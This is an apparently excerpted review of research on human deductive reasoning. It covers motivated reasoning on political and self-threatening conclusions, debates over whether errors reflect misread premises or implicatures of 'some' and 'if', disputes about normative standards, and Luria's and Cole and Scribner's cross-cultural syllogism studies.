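The review also covers a version of the task in which people make a series of choices and see the result of each immediately. In the first such study, by Johnson-Laird and Wason (1970), nearly everyone began by choosing items that matched the rule (q). They soon realised that only the other items (not q) could refute it, and by the end they were all choosing every not-q item.

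## Does wanting a conclusion to be true change what seems to follow?

People have a reason to look for exceptions to a rule if they hope it is false, and to avoid looking if they hope it is true. Psychologists use the term "motivated reasoning" for reasoning shaped by the wish to reach a particular conclusion. Wishing that something is true is different from believing it. A smoker may wish that some cigarettes were not addictive while being sure that they all are. The conclusion "some cigarettes are not addictive" was unbelievable to the Plymouth students, and this smoker also finds it unbelievable but would welcome it. A patient who expects bad news faces a conclusion that is believable but unwelcome.

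Most experiments cannot separate the effect of wanting a conclusion to be true from the effect of believing it, because people usually want their beliefs to be true. Someone who believes that gun control prevents shootings normally hopes that it does. If that person accepts a bad argument for gun control, either the belief or the wish could be responsible, and the wish may have helped to produce the belief.

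### Wishes need justifications

Social psychologists once assumed that people believe things because they want to. In the 1970s critics replied that every such finding could be explained without wishes. For example, a student who has usually done well has some reason to blame a bad mark on the exam. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, thought the dispute had lasted partly because researchers had not explored how a wish could affect reasoning.

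In Kunda's account, people who want a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and they draw the conclusion only if they succeed. The wish affects which memories, beliefs and rules they look for. People who want to believe they will do well at university may recall more of their successes than their failures, and think up reasons why their personality suits them to study. They feel objective because they have reasons, and they don't notice that they could have found reasons for the opposite conclusion. Kunda wrote that people can believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", and strong arguments often make them accept conclusions they don't want.

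Kunda separates wanting a particular conclusion to be true from wanting to be accurate. People who expect to justify a judgement to others think harder and rely less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. But wanting to be accurate helps only people who know a better method, recognise that it is better and can recall it.

Her account, applied to deduction, resembles Johnson-Laird and Oakhill's explanation of belief bias, with a wish in place of a belief. It predicts that people search harder for a counterexample when they dislike the conclusion, so a wish should matter most when the argument is invalid and a counterexample exists.

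### Rules that people would hate to be true

Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002), tested how wishes affect reasoning on the four-card problem. They think people ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim they like, and "Must I believe this?" about one they don't. It is easy to answer yes to the first question, because almost any claim has something in its favour. The second is close to asking whether a conclusion is logically necessary, and people who ask it should notice the not-q card that most people neglect.

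In the first experiment, 44 Cornell students answered 24 questions about how strong and changeable their emotions were, and learned from their answers whether they were high or low in "emotional lability". The experimenter then described a study of monks and rabbis. Some students tested the hypothesis that every man in the study with low lability had died early, and others tested the same hypothesis about high lability. For about half of the students, the hypothesis concerned people with their own level of lability. Four cards, which read "low", "high", "early death" and "late death", each represented one of the men, and the students chose two to turn over.

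In the second experiment, 80 students thought of stereotypes about groups they belonged to. The experimenter wrote one on a blackboard as the rule to test, such as "all women are bad drivers", and the students chose which of four people they needed to know more about. This time they could choose as many as they liked.

| Rule | Students | Solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Early death for people like oneself | 24 | 46% |
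| Early death for other people | 20 | 10% |
| Negative stereotype, own group | 31 | 52% |
| Negative stereotype, another group | 25 | 16% |
| Positive stereotype, own group | 14 | 14% |
| Positive stereotype, another group | 10 | 20% |

Nearly everyone chose the p card, so the difference came from how often people chose the not-q card, such as the one for the man who died late. Students did badly on nasty rules about other people and on flattering rules about their own group, so neither an unpleasant subject nor a familiar one was enough to help.

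Disbelief is harder to rule out. Dawson and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which people did better on rules that they knew or strongly suspected to be false, whether or not they disliked them. A woman who drives well resents the claim that "all women are bad drivers", but she also knows it is false. The first experiment is better evidence for the effect of a wish, because the students were unlikely to have opinions about emotional lability and death, and their hypotheses were assigned at random. Even so, healthy students expect to live long, so they may have found it implausible that people like them die early. The sample was also small. Eleven of the 24 threatened students solved the problem, compared with two of the 20 others. Choosing two cards at random would succeed one time in six.

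Dawson and colleagues suppose that the threatened students were thinking "this can't be right", rather than that one tests a rule by looking for exceptions. They don't claim that these students had become better logicians, and they doubt that the advantage would carry over to a version of the task with letters and numbers. A general wish to do well does not have the same effect. When people are offered money for the right answer to the selection task, they mostly try harder but still fail.

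### Political arguments

Researchers use political conclusions because the same sentence pleases one group and annoys another. In *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019) ran three studies asking people whether political arguments were logically sound, using "sound" to mean valid.

| | Participants | Arguments each | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 924 visitors to a research website | 16, in formal wording | 73% |
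| Study 2 | 1,489 visitors to another research website | 4, in everyday wording | 53% |
| Study 3 | 1,109 people in a nationally representative sample, without moderates | 4, in everyday wording | 56% |

One formal argument had the premises that every dangerous drug should be illegal and that marijuana is a dangerous drug. Its conclusion, that marijuana should be illegal, follows validly. In one of the everyday arguments, Judge Wilson believes that if a living thing is not a person, one has the right to end its life, and that a fetus is a person. She concludes that nobody has the right to end the life of a fetus. This inference, called denying the antecedent (DA), is invalid because her premises don't cover when one may end the life of a person.

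In the first study, the odds that people would call an argument sound were about 8.6 times higher if it was valid. Politics had a smaller effect: with each unit of conservatism, people became about 4 percentage points more likely to accept a conservative conclusion and 4 points less likely to accept a liberal one. In the second study, validity raised soundness ratings by 0.66 points on a six-point scale, while each unit of conservatism widened the gap between ratings of conservative and liberal conclusions by 0.16 points. The figures in the third study were 0.55 and 0.08. Gampa and colleagues call the political effects modest but persistent. A short training session before the second study did not remove them.

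These studies also cannot show whether the left or the right is more biased. In the third study, the average gap between agreement with the liberal conclusions and agreement with the conservative ones was 0.39 points for liberals and 1.48 for conservatives, so the arguments gave conservatives more opportunity to show bias. The two groups did equally well on arguments without political content, such as one about who may take part in the invented Ump Festival.

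Other researchers have found similar results. *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (Keller, Hazelaar and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2020 study by Calvillo, Swan and Rutchick in which liberals more readily accepted liberal conclusions and conservatives more readily accepted conservative ones. People who scored well on cognitive reflection reasoned better overall but were no less partisan. Aspernäs, Erlandsson and Nilsson (2023) tested a representative sample of 1,005 Swedes. People on both the left and the right did better when the correct answer suited their politics, especially on disputed issues such as climate change and asylum.

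Keller and colleagues ran four studies. They recorded people's politics some days before the reasoning task to make the connection less obvious. Each argument had an invented middle term. In one valid argument, the premises are that every abortion is a mib and every mib is a personal choice, and the conclusion is that every abortion is a personal choice. In an invalid one, the premises are that everything dangerous to our traditions is a pav and every pav is a same-sex marriage, and the conclusion is that every same-sex marriage endangers our traditions. This argument is invalid for the same reason as the rose argument. The third study had 439 American participants. The table gives the share of arguments accepted by people at the two ends and in the middle of the political scale.

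| | Very liberal (43 people) | Moderate (83) | Very conservative (39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, liberal conclusion | 87% | 88% | 74% |
| Valid, conservative conclusion | 74% | 81% | 91% |
| Invalid, liberal conclusion | 60% | 57% | 41% |
| Invalid, conservative conclusion | 48% | 53% | 60% |

Averaged over valid and invalid arguments, very liberal people accepted liberal conclusions about 13 percentage points more often than conservative conclusions, while very conservative people favoured conservative conclusions by 18 points. Validity had a larger effect on both groups, changing acceptance by 27 points among very liberal people and 32 points among very conservative people. Strong political views did not make people worse at the task overall. Very liberal people judged 63 per cent of the political arguments correctly, compared with 65 per cent for moderates and 66 per cent for very conservative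 people. Politics changed which mistakes people made, as would happen if people only lowered their cutoff for accepting conclusions they favoured.

The table does not fit the idea that people search harder for flaws in arguments they dislike. If they did, politics should have mattered more for invalid arguments than for valid ones, but it mattered about equally for both. Gampa and colleagues found no reliable difference either.

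Half of the participants in Keller's third study earned ten cents for each correct answer and could roughly double their pay. They averaged 16.3 correct answers out of 24, against 15.8 for the others, and their politics affected them just as much. In opinion polls, paying for accuracy has made people less inclined to give answers just to support their party, so the participants were probably not favoring their side on purpose. In Kunda's terms, the money gave them a reason to be accurate but didn't give them a better method.

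In the last study, 95 German students, nearly all of them environmentalists, accepted 52 per cent of invalid arguments with environmentalist conclusions and 35 per cent of those with the opposite conclusions.

All of these results could come from belief alone. Keller and colleagues also included arguments on subjects that hardly anybody cares about, with conclusions such as "all steel hammers are hard" and "all steel hammers are soft". In the third study, people accepted the true conclusions about 22 points more often than the false ones. This gap was larger than the 13 and 18 points for politics, though presumably nobody wanted the conclusions about hammers to be true.

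### Are skilled reasoners more partisan?

If people use their reasoning to defend what they want to believe, those who reason well should defend it better. In 2017 Dan Kahan and colleagues reported evidence of this in an experiment on how people interpret figures about gun control. In an invented example, crime fell in 150 cities that banned handguns and rose in 50, while it fell in 45 cities without a ban and rose in 5. Crime therefore fell in 75 per cent of the cities with a ban and 90 per cent of those without, but the ban looks successful because the figure of 150 stands out.

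A supporter of gun control may stop at the tempting answer. An opponent has a reason to check it, but only one who is good with numbers will find the mistake. Numerical skill should therefore widen the gap between the two sides, and Kahan and colleagues found that it did. They called this motivated numeracy, which *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) defines as selective use of one's reasoning capacity to protect valued beliefs.

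Later studies have mostly failed to confirm the effect. Ballarini and Sloman reported that they could not replicate it, though a guest post published by the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), Kahan's research group, disputed whether their experiment was a convincing replication. The larger replication in 2021, whose researchers had fixed their plan in advance, did not find it either. In a Swedish experiment on immigration and crime, Lind and colleagues found the reverse, that numerical skill protected people against political bias.

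Studies of political syllogisms also found little sign that skill makes people more partisan. Reflection made no difference to the bias in the 2020 study. In Sweden, right-wing participants who scored higher on analytical thinking did better on the arguments whose correct answers suited the left, but no better on those that suited the right, which suggests that analytical thinking reduced their bias. Kahan's explanation may still hold for some problems, since people can only choose when to calculate a percentage if they know how, but it now looks unlikely that skill generally increases bias.

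### The same pattern without a wish

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object to two common study designs. In one, researchers describe a study's methods identically but vary whether its result suits the reader's politics. In the other, the same information comes with an endorsement from the reader's own party or the opposing one. Readers typically prefer the version that suits their side. But their earlier beliefs can also make one result seem more plausible, or one source more reliable, than the other.

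Suppose a study has an 80 per cent chance of being sound. If it is sound, it gives the true answer; otherwise, its answer is a coin toss. It concludes that a policy does not work. Anna had been 90 per cent sure that the policy works, and Ben had been 90 per cent sure that it doesn't.

- For Anna, the chance of a sound study with this result was 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the chance of an unsound one with this result was 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The study is therefore sound with a probability of 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 44 per cent.
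- For Ben, the first figure is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the study is sound with a probability of 0.72 ÷ 0.82, or 88 per cent.

Ben now rates the same study twice as highly as Anna does, though both have reasoned correctly from their earlier beliefs, and this could happen even if neither cared about the policy. *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, a 2019 review, similarly concludes that the evidence on climate change is consistent with people wanting to be accurate but disagreeing about what is credible.

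Kahan (2016) replies that people's beliefs may result from what they want. People who want to share their group's views will both hold those views and trust whatever supports them, so their earlier beliefs will seem to determine what they trust. The Cultural Cognition Project points out that the two explanations make different predictions about new issues. If only prior beliefs matter, left and right should not differ on an issue nobody has an opinion on yet.

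Gampa and colleagues chose syllogisms partly to avoid this problem. Anna's earlier beliefs justify her doubts about a study, but no earlier belief can justify calling an invalid argument valid when people are told to assume the premises are true. The participants therefore did make mistakes, but their beliefs could have caused those mistakes as easily as their wishes.

### Separating the wish from the belief

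To separate the effects of wishes and beliefs, researchers need to change what people want while keeping what they believe the same. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) describes a method for this that Michael Thaler published in 2024. Each person estimates a number by giving the value they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. They then receive a message, which may be true or false, that the truth is above or below that value. Since the person thought both equally likely, neither message should seem more trustworthy. Yet people tended to put more trust in messages that moved their beliefs in the direction they wanted. In a 2024 experiment by Exley and Kessler, people made mistakes in simple addition when the wrong total led to a more pleasant belief.

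*Of preferences and priors* reports four studies with 4,010 participants, some of whom judged the quality of political research before they knew its results. Their ratings served as a benchmark for the ratings of people who already knew the results. The researchers also measured participants' prior beliefs and preferences and found that each biased evaluations separately, so prior belief did not account for the whole effect.

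Little and Nunnari varied the order in which people received information. Someone who learns rationally should reach the same belief whichever piece comes first, but a wish can distort only how people take in information they receive after forming the wish. They used real American ballot propositions, proposed laws that voters decide on directly. In the first study, participants saw which party's politicians supported a proposition either before or after reading reasons for and against it. An endorsement from their own party strongly influenced them, but no more when it came first, so it did not seem to distort how they read the reasons.

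In the second study, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against the proposition. When they learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 per cent. People who knew they would argue in favour also grew more favourable as they read, although everyone saw the same mixture of reasons. A test of whether they remembered more of the information that suited them was inconclusive. Little and Nunnari suggest that motivated reasoning about politics is less common than many people think and occurs mainly when people are arguing.

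These experiments concern what people believe based on evidence. A similar test of deduction could use an invented conclusion, such as that all blorks are red, and randomly choose which participants would win a prize if it were true. Everyone would first rate how likely the conclusion is, then judge the same valid and invalid arguments for it. If those who stood to win accepted more of the invalid arguments, despite rating the conclusion no more likely than the others did, the wish would explain the difference. Dawson's first experiment came close, but her students chose which evidence to look at and did not judge whether a conclusion followed.

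## Are the mistakes failures of logic or different readings of the question?

Psychologists score people's answers against their own reading of an argument, but participants may be reasoning about a slightly different one. Gerardus Heymans thought that people who commit fallacies misread the premises and then infer correctly. The American psychologist Mary Henle revived this idea in *On the relation between logic and thinking* (1962), arguing that people who seem illogical have often changed, dropped or added a premise and then reasoned validly.

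### Henle's students

Henle gave graduate students short arguments in everyday language and asked them to write down whether the conclusion followed, and why. In one, a woman says that it is important to talk about things that are in our minds, and that household problems are in our minds because we spend so much time in the kitchen. She concludes that it is important to talk about household problems. The argument is valid, but one student rejected it because it is not important to talk about the things in our minds unless they worry us. The student was disputing a premise instead of judging what followed from it. Henle called this a failure to accept the logical task and did not count it as an error of inference.

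Parrott (1967), in *The Effects of Premise Content on Accuracy and Solution Time*, lists Henle's three other sources of error as restating a premise, leaving one out and adding one. In another of Henle's problems, the premises are that many youngsters don't get enough vitamins and that some vitamin deficiencies are dangerous to health, and the conclusion is that the health of many youngsters is in danger. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the youngsters may lack only vitamins that they can safely do without. But someone who restates the second premise by dropping only the word "some", and so remembers it as "vitamin deficiencies are dangerous", is right to accept the conclusion.

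Parrott tested the idea on 99 students at Michigan State University. He reasoned that if people go wrong by misreading premises, they should do worst when one premise is true and the other false, because such a pair is easy to misread. He wrote three tests with the same logical structure. Students did best when both premises were false, less well when both were true, and worst when one was true and the other false. The result fits Henle's theory, but Parrott did not observe anyone restating a premise, and he thought a theory of mental conflict fitted his data better.

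Henle's list also makes her theory hard to refute. In the Plymouth experiments on belief bias, nearly half of the students denied that "some cigarettes are not addictive" followed from premises that implied it. Henle could reply that these students had not accepted the task, and she could explain almost any other wrong answer by a missing or extra premise. Testing the theory requires evidence of how people understood the question, apart from the answers they gave.

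### Smedslund's circle

In 1970 the Norwegian psychologist Jan Smedslund argued that such evidence is impossible to get. To find out whether people reason logically, a psychologist must know how they understood the premises, and can learn this only by asking what they think the premises imply, exclude or leave open. But their answers reveal what they understood only if they are reasoning logically.

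Suppose Ben hears that if Anna is at work, her phone is off. He then learns that her phone is off and concludes that she is at work. He may have understood the sentence and reasoned badly, or he may have taken it to mean "if and only if" and reasoned well. Both explanations are still possible even if a psychologist asks him whether Anna's phone could be off when she is somewhere else and he says no. Smedslund concluded that psychologists should always assume that people are logical and study only what people understand.

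The circularity is less serious than it looks, because a psychologist has to assume only that people get some inferences right. Nearly everyone accepts modus ponens (MP), so it is reasonable to use easy inferences like that one to establish how somebody reads a sentence, and then to test harder ones. If Ben says that Anna's phone may well be off when she is at the cinema, but insists that she must be at work because it is off, he has contradicted himself. Smedslund could answer that Ben changed his reading between the two questions. That is possible, but if every contradiction counts as a change of reading, no answer Ben could give would show that he was illogical.

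Experimenters can also reword the sentences. If an error comes from reading a sentence one way, it should disappear when the new wording rules out that reading.

### What "some" and "if" suggest

The philosopher Paul Grice explained in the 1970s why listeners often take a sentence to mean more than it strictly does. They assume that speakers are cooperative and give as much information as the listener needs. If James tells Sarah that some of the employees are in the union, she infers that some are not, because he would have said "all" if he had meant all. Grice called a meaning suggested in this way an implicature. James can add "in fact, all of them are" without contradicting himself, so the implicature is not part of the sentence's strict meaning. Logicians use "some" in the strict sense of "at least one, and possibly all".

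The word "if" often carries a similar suggestion. Evcen and Barner (2025), in *Preschoolers Compute Literal and Pragmatic Meanings of Conditionals with Contextual Support*, give the example of a father who says, "If you eat your broccoli, you'll get a candy." If tidying the room would also earn a candy, a cooperative father would have mentioned it, so the child concludes that only eating the broccoli will earn one. On that reading, denying the antecedent (DA) is valid, because a child who doesn't eat the broccoli won't get a candy.

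Evcen and Barner told 30 adults and 60 children aged four and five stories about shoppers who put things in a box for an animal. They heard that if the boy bought toys, the cat would find toys in the box, and then that he had not bought any. When the boy was the only shopper, adults answered that the cat would find toys 13 per cent of the time, and children 15 per cent. When a girl had already bought toys, adults gave that answer 66 per cent of the time, and children 76 per cent. The two groups changed their answers in much the same way. However, the second story is a weak test of how they understood "if", because anyone who had seen the toys in the girl's basket could answer without thinking about the conditional.

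The suggestion carried by "some" can make an invalid argument valid. One of the problems that Schmidt and Thompson used has these premises:

- Some of the chemists are not beekeepers.
- All of the beekeepers are musicians.

On the textbook reading, it does not follow that some of the musicians are chemists. Suppose that Ann and Ben are the only chemists, and that Carl is the only beekeeper and the only musician. Both premises are true, since neither chemist keeps bees and the one beekeeper is a musician, but no musician is a chemist.

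In conversation, "some of the chemists are not beekeepers" suggests that others are. That reading rules out the case of Ann, Ben and Carl and makes the conclusion follow. At least one chemist keeps bees and every beekeeper is a musician, so at least one musician is a chemist.

However, the conclusion also contains the word "some". Suppose that Ann and Ben are the chemists and that Ann is the only beekeeper and the only musician. The premises are true even in the conversational sense, but *all* of the musicians are chemists, so the conclusion is false if "some" means "some but not all". A person who read "some" that way throughout should therefore also reject the conclusion. The conversational reading justifies accepting the conclusion only for people who apply that reading to the premises alone.

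### Fixing the words

In a 1995 study by Stephen Newstead, explaining the logical meaning of "some" to participants reduced the answers that fitted the conversational reading from 28 to 19 per cent. But people have to keep such an explanation in mind while they reason. Schmidt and Thompson (2008), in *“At Least One” Problem with “Some” Formal Reasoning Paradigms*, instead replaced "some" with "at least one".

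Participants answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". The correct answer to every problem shown here, including the versions with "not", was "maybe". The table gives the share of correct answers.

| | People | "Some" | "At least one" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some chemists are beekeepers. Are all of them? | 24 | 36% | 65% |
| The same, with new participants | 27 | 43% | 82% |
| Some chemists are beekeepers. Are some of them not? | 24 | 31% | 51% |
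| The same, with new participants | 27 | 36% | 66% |
| Two premises, with a conclusion that the conversational reading rules out | 78 | 22% | 44% |
| Two premises, with a conclusion that the conversational reading supports | 78 | 33% | 48% |

The change of wording helped with every kind of problem, so part of what psychologists had counted as bad logic was people reading the words in their ordinary English sense. The clearest case was the step from "all" to "some". Told that all the chemists are beekeepers, people denied in about a third of their answers that some of them are, but in only 3 per cent that at least one is.

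With two premises, more than half of the answers were still wrong. People who read "at least one" did only somewhat better than the one-third they would have got right by guessing among the three options. Schmidt and Thompson suggest that some participants may still have misunderstood the wording, and that others ran out of working memory or did not grasp the difference between what is possible and what is necessary.

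Helsabeck, in a thesis at Michigan State, had made the same change of wording and found almost no effect. People's scores on the two versions were similar, with a correlation of 0.90. The results probably differ because Schmidt and Thompson used only two-premise problems in which the readings of "some" lead to different answers. The ambiguity probably matters much less on a general test of syllogisms.

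### "If and only if"

If people accept affirming the consequent (AC) because they hear "if" as "if and only if", they should accept it about equally often with either wording. Blochowiak, Castelain and colleagues (2022) tested this with students in the United States in *If and only if people were logical!*. One experiment, with 100 students, used letters, as in "if there is a C, then there is a U". Another, with 172, used everyday causes and effects, where the effect had either few or many other possible causes. The table shows how often the students accepted each argument.

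| | "If" | "If and only if" |
|---|---|---|
| MP, letters | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| AC, letters | 43.5% | 46.1% |
| AC, everyday, few other causes | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| AC, everyday, many other causes | 84.5% | 92.5% |

AC is invalid with "if" but valid with "if and only if". The two figures for letters fit the idea that people treat the wordings alike, but not the idea that they read both as "if and only if" and reason correctly. Anyone who did so would accept AC every time, and more than half of the answers rejected it. With letters, most students either regularly accepted AC (40) or regularly rejected it (52), and the split was the same under both wordings. So the students who rejected AC with "if" cannot all have been reasoning carefully, because others rejected it just as firmly when it was valid.

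Some of the students may not have known exactly what "if and only if" means, since people rarely use the phrase outside mathematics. Smedslund's circle is a difficulty here. Blochowiak and colleagues conclude from differences in reading times that people do distinguish the two phrases, and that on abstract problems they adopt a general policy of either accepting or rejecting such conclusions.

The idea that people add "only if" for themselves explains mistakes better when the conditionals are about everyday subjects. Students accepted AC most of the time. When the conditional used "if" and few other causes came to mind, they also took about an eighth of a second longer to read the second premise of AC than that of MP. There was hardly any delay when many other causes came to mind. Blochowiak and colleagues think the students used the extra time to strengthen "if" to "if and only if". That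 would explain the errors about everyday causes, but not those about letters, which psychologists had long used because they seemed to test logic alone.

### Asking people what they thought

Stenning and van Lambalgen interviewed students while they worked on Wason's selection task and found doubts that the students' choices alone would not have revealed. Some students thought the rule could have exceptions, so a single vowel with an odd number on the back did not clearly make it false. Others were reluctant to suppose that the experimenter would tell them something untrue.

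Another difficulty was that whether to turn over one card can depend on what is behind another. If the A has an odd number on its back, the rule is false and there is no need to turn over the 7. A student may sensibly want to see the back of the A before deciding about the 7, but the task requires all the choices in advance. Stenning and van Lambalgen then ran experiments with instructions that removed some of these doubts. More people chose the right cards, though most still did not.

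Stenning and van Lambalgen also think that people may be using a different logic. In Byrne's experiment about the student with an essay to write, an extra sentence about the library led people to withdraw a conclusion that follows in textbook logic. Stenning and van Lambalgen read the first conditional as "if she has an essay to write, and nothing unusual prevents it, she will study late in the library". People then assume that nothing unusual is happening unless something suggests it, which logicians call closed-world reasoning. The sentence about the library suggests an obstacle, so they are right to withdraw the conclusion. Likewise, if she has no essay and nobody has mentioned another reason to study, it follows by closed-world reasoning that she will not study, so DA is a correct inference.

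This theory is precise, not just an excuse, because it specifies which extra sentences should change people's minds. However, it does not fully settle what the participants were doing. A tutor's questions can create the doubts that people then express, and people who have accepted a wrong answer often look for a way to justify it.

### Who gets the textbook answer?

If most mistakes were sensible readings of an ambiguous question, clever people should make them about as often as anyone else. In a 2000 article, Keith Stanovich and Richard West collected their studies of how reasoning performance relates to scores on American college entrance tests. Students with higher scores more often gave the textbook answer to syllogisms in which belief and logic conflict, and solved the selection task with arbitrary rules. The correlations were around 0.4 to 0.5, so test scores accounted for roughly a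 fifth of the differences in performance.

Stanovich and West concluded that careless slips cannot explain most of the errors, because slips occur at random and would not appear consistently in one person's answers to several kinds of problem. They also concluded that when able people favour the textbook answer, this is some evidence that the answer rests on the correct reading of the problem. By the same reasoning, they thought the experimenters might have chosen the wrong standard for some probability problems, where students with higher scores were no more likely to give the standard answer.

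Critics replied that college entrance tests reward people for reading a question as the examiner intends. The correlation may therefore show that able students are better at guessing what a psychologist wants, not better at logic. Stanovich and West could accept part of this, since they think good reasoning depends partly on the ability to set aside background knowledge when a problem requires it. They also found that ability mattered less for rules about what people may do than for arbitrary rules, but Kaufman and colleagues found the opposite.

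### Who sets the standard?

Calling an answer a mistake requires a standard, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about where that standard comes from. The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that experiments could never show that ordinary people are irrational. Linguists work out the grammar of a language from what its speakers find acceptable, and Cohen thought a theory of correct reasoning must likewise start from ordinary people's intuitions about particular arguments and then make them consistent. If the standard comes from their intuitions, people must have the ability to meet it, even if fatigue, distraction or a misleading question sometimes stops them from using that ability.

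This looks like the position that Frege attacked, in which people's habits of inference become the test of valid inference. But Cohen can still count AC as invalid, even though most people accept it with abstract material in many experiments, because people also have intuitions about counterexamples. Someone who accepts the argument about roses will usually give it up on seeing that it would also prove that humans are flowers. A theory that makes these intuitions consistent has to count AC as invalid. However, if people need help to notice that their intuitions conflict, their unaided judgements can be wrong on a large scale, as the experimenters had been saying.

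Oaksford and Chater think psychologists should judge reasoning by probability theory rather than logic, because everyday conclusions are nearly always uncertain and open to revision. By that standard, many supposed errors are good guesses. Their analysis of the selection task counts a choice as correct if it maximises the information a person can expect to gain. When vowels and even numbers are both rare, the best cards to turn over are the A and the 4.

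Probability theory still separates valid from invalid arguments. For MP, suppose that someone is 90 per cent sure that Anna's phone is off if she is at work, and 90 per cent sure that she is at work. The probability that her phone is off must then be at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. For AC, even if the person is certain that her phone is off whenever she is at work, and certain that it is off now, the probability that she is at work could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. By the probabilistic standard, then, people can reasonably call the conclusion of AC likely because of what else they know, but they are wrong to think that the premises guarantee it.

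Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans proposed in 2011 that psychologists should stop grading answers. Most problems can be judged by several standards, and they saw no way to choose between those standards by experiment. Concluding that people ought to reason by probability because they do reason that way derives an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers consider a fallacy. Elqayam and Evans also argued that looking for errors distracts researchers from finding out how people think. Linguists describe how people speak without correcting their grammar, and they wanted psychologists to treat reasoning the same way. They were still willing to ask whether people's thinking helps them reach their goals.

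Others wanted to keep some standards but soften them. The British psychologists Edward Stupple and Linden Ball favoured norms that take account of context, the limits of the human mind and people's goals. The philosopher Aliya Dewey, in *Arbitrating Norms for Reasoning Tasks*, finds this position unstable. If a norm is better the more closely it fits what people do, the best norm would be one that nobody ever breaks, and such a norm could not identify any errors.

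Dewey defends the strict norms of logic and mathematics, but for a limited purpose. Psychologists have to design a problem before they know how people will approach it, so the standard for a solution has to come from the instructions, not the results. In the bat-and-ball problem, for example, five cents is the only answer that meets the stated conditions. Researchers could sort the answers into odd and even numbers instead, but that would have nothing to do with the problem. If they didn't sort the answers into right and wrong, they would miss the puzzling fact that the most popular one is wrong.

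Dewey applies the same reasoning to the selection task. The instructions ask which cards people *must* turn over to determine whether the rule is true. Choosing the cards likely to be most informative does not answer that question, so Oaksford and Chater's standard cannot define the correct answer. It may still be the right account of what people's minds are doing and whether they do it well. Dewey therefore separates success at a task from rationality and allows each its own norms.

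This removes much of Elqayam and Evans's quarrel with their opponents, because a psychologist can record that an answer is wrong without calling the person irrational. It works less well when the instructions are ambiguous. A student who read that some chemists are not beekeepers, took this to mean that others are, and concluded that some musicians are chemists was wrong by the logician's definition of "some". But if nobody had told the student which definition to use, the instructions allowed more than one right answer.

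## Can schooling and training teach people to keep the two apart?

Most of the adults in these experiments had spent many years at school, where they got used to answering questions on the questioner's terms. Since the 1930s, psychologists have compared such people with adults who never went to school, to find out whether schooling enables people to distinguish between what follows from the premises and what they know to be true.

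### Cotton and white bears

In the early 1930s Alexander Luria led two expeditions to villages in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia, where the Soviet state was opening schools and collectivising farms. Scholars were then arguing about whether people without writing think by different rules. The French philosopher Lucien Lévy-Bruhl called their thinking "prelogical" and held that contradictions did not trouble them. The English psychologist W. H. R. Rivers replied that such people followed the same logical laws as everyone else but sorted the world into different categories. Luria wrote in *The Making of Mind* that both sides relied on anecdotes from explorers and missionaries.

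Luria's team talked with villagers in tea houses and around campfires, and gradually introduced problems that resembled riddles the villagers already knew. Some problems drew on local experience. In one, the team told villagers that cotton grows well where it is hot and dry and that England is cold and damp, then asked whether cotton could grow there. Other problems, like the one about white bears in the Far North, were about things outside the villagers' experience.

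*Looking for logic in all the wrong places* (Counihan, 2008) reprints the results. All fifteen illiterate villagers solved the problems like the one about cotton, nine at once and six after the interviewer pressed them to go by his words. On problems like the one about bears, two succeeded at once, four succeeded after the same prompt, and nine never did. Fifteen young farm activists with a little schooling solved both kinds immediately. In the interview with the farmer who would speak only of what he had seen, a young Uzbek who was listening answered for him: "From your words it means that bears there are white."

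Luria thought that the villagers distrusted premises from outside their experience and did not treat them as holding for every case, so they took the argument as a set of separate statements. When he asked people to repeat the premises that precious metals do not rust and that gold is a precious metal, one person replied with two questions: "Do precious metals rust or not? Does gold rust or not?" Yet Luria also wrote that the same people drew correct conclusions about matters that directly concerned them.

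The cotton problem is weak evidence for that. Hawkins and colleagues point out that someone who knows how cotton grows can answer correctly without using the premises at all. The villagers' interview answers are more informative. A 37-year-old man who had been only to the Kashgar country told Luria that cotton would grow in England if the land was like Kashgar, and would not if it was cold. Luria thought that such people were avoiding the task. Counihan disagrees and argues that the man was reasoning, but from premises he had adjusted to fit what he knew.

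### The chief's goat

In the 1960s and 1970s Michael Cole, Sylvia Scribner and their colleagues gave similar problems to the Kpelle, a farming people in Liberia. *Culture and Thought* (Cole and Scribner, 1974) reports that villagers answered 33 per cent correctly, mostly for the wrong reason, while young adults in high school answered 90 per cent correctly. Among children aged 10 to 14, those who had never been to school answered like the villagers, and those who had reached third grade more like the high-school students.

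Scribner also sorted the reasons people gave for their answers. Counihan reports these figures:

| | Reason came from the premises | Reason came from own knowledge | Irrelevant or no reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kpelle villagers | 22% | 68% | 10% |
| Kpelle students | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| American students | 82% | 3% | 15% |

One villager was told that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that Mr Smith is not a rice farmer, and was asked whether Mr Smith was a Kpelle man. By modus tollens (MT), Mr Smith is not. The villager replied that he could answer if he knew the man in person, but he did not know him, so he could not answer. This reply is itself a conditional argument, in the form of denying the antecedent (DA), though he obviously meant that he could answer *only* if he knew the man.

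Scribner suspected that people were often working on a different problem from the one she had set, so she asked them to repeat it. In one problem, the chief's brother gave the chief either a goat or a chicken, and did not give him a goat. Did he give him a chicken? The man she asked said yes, because he knew it. When he repeated the problem, he left out the fact that the brother had not given a goat, and he left it out again after she reread the whole problem slowly. Adults elsewhere find this inference about as easy as modus ponens, but he could not make it without the premise he had left out.

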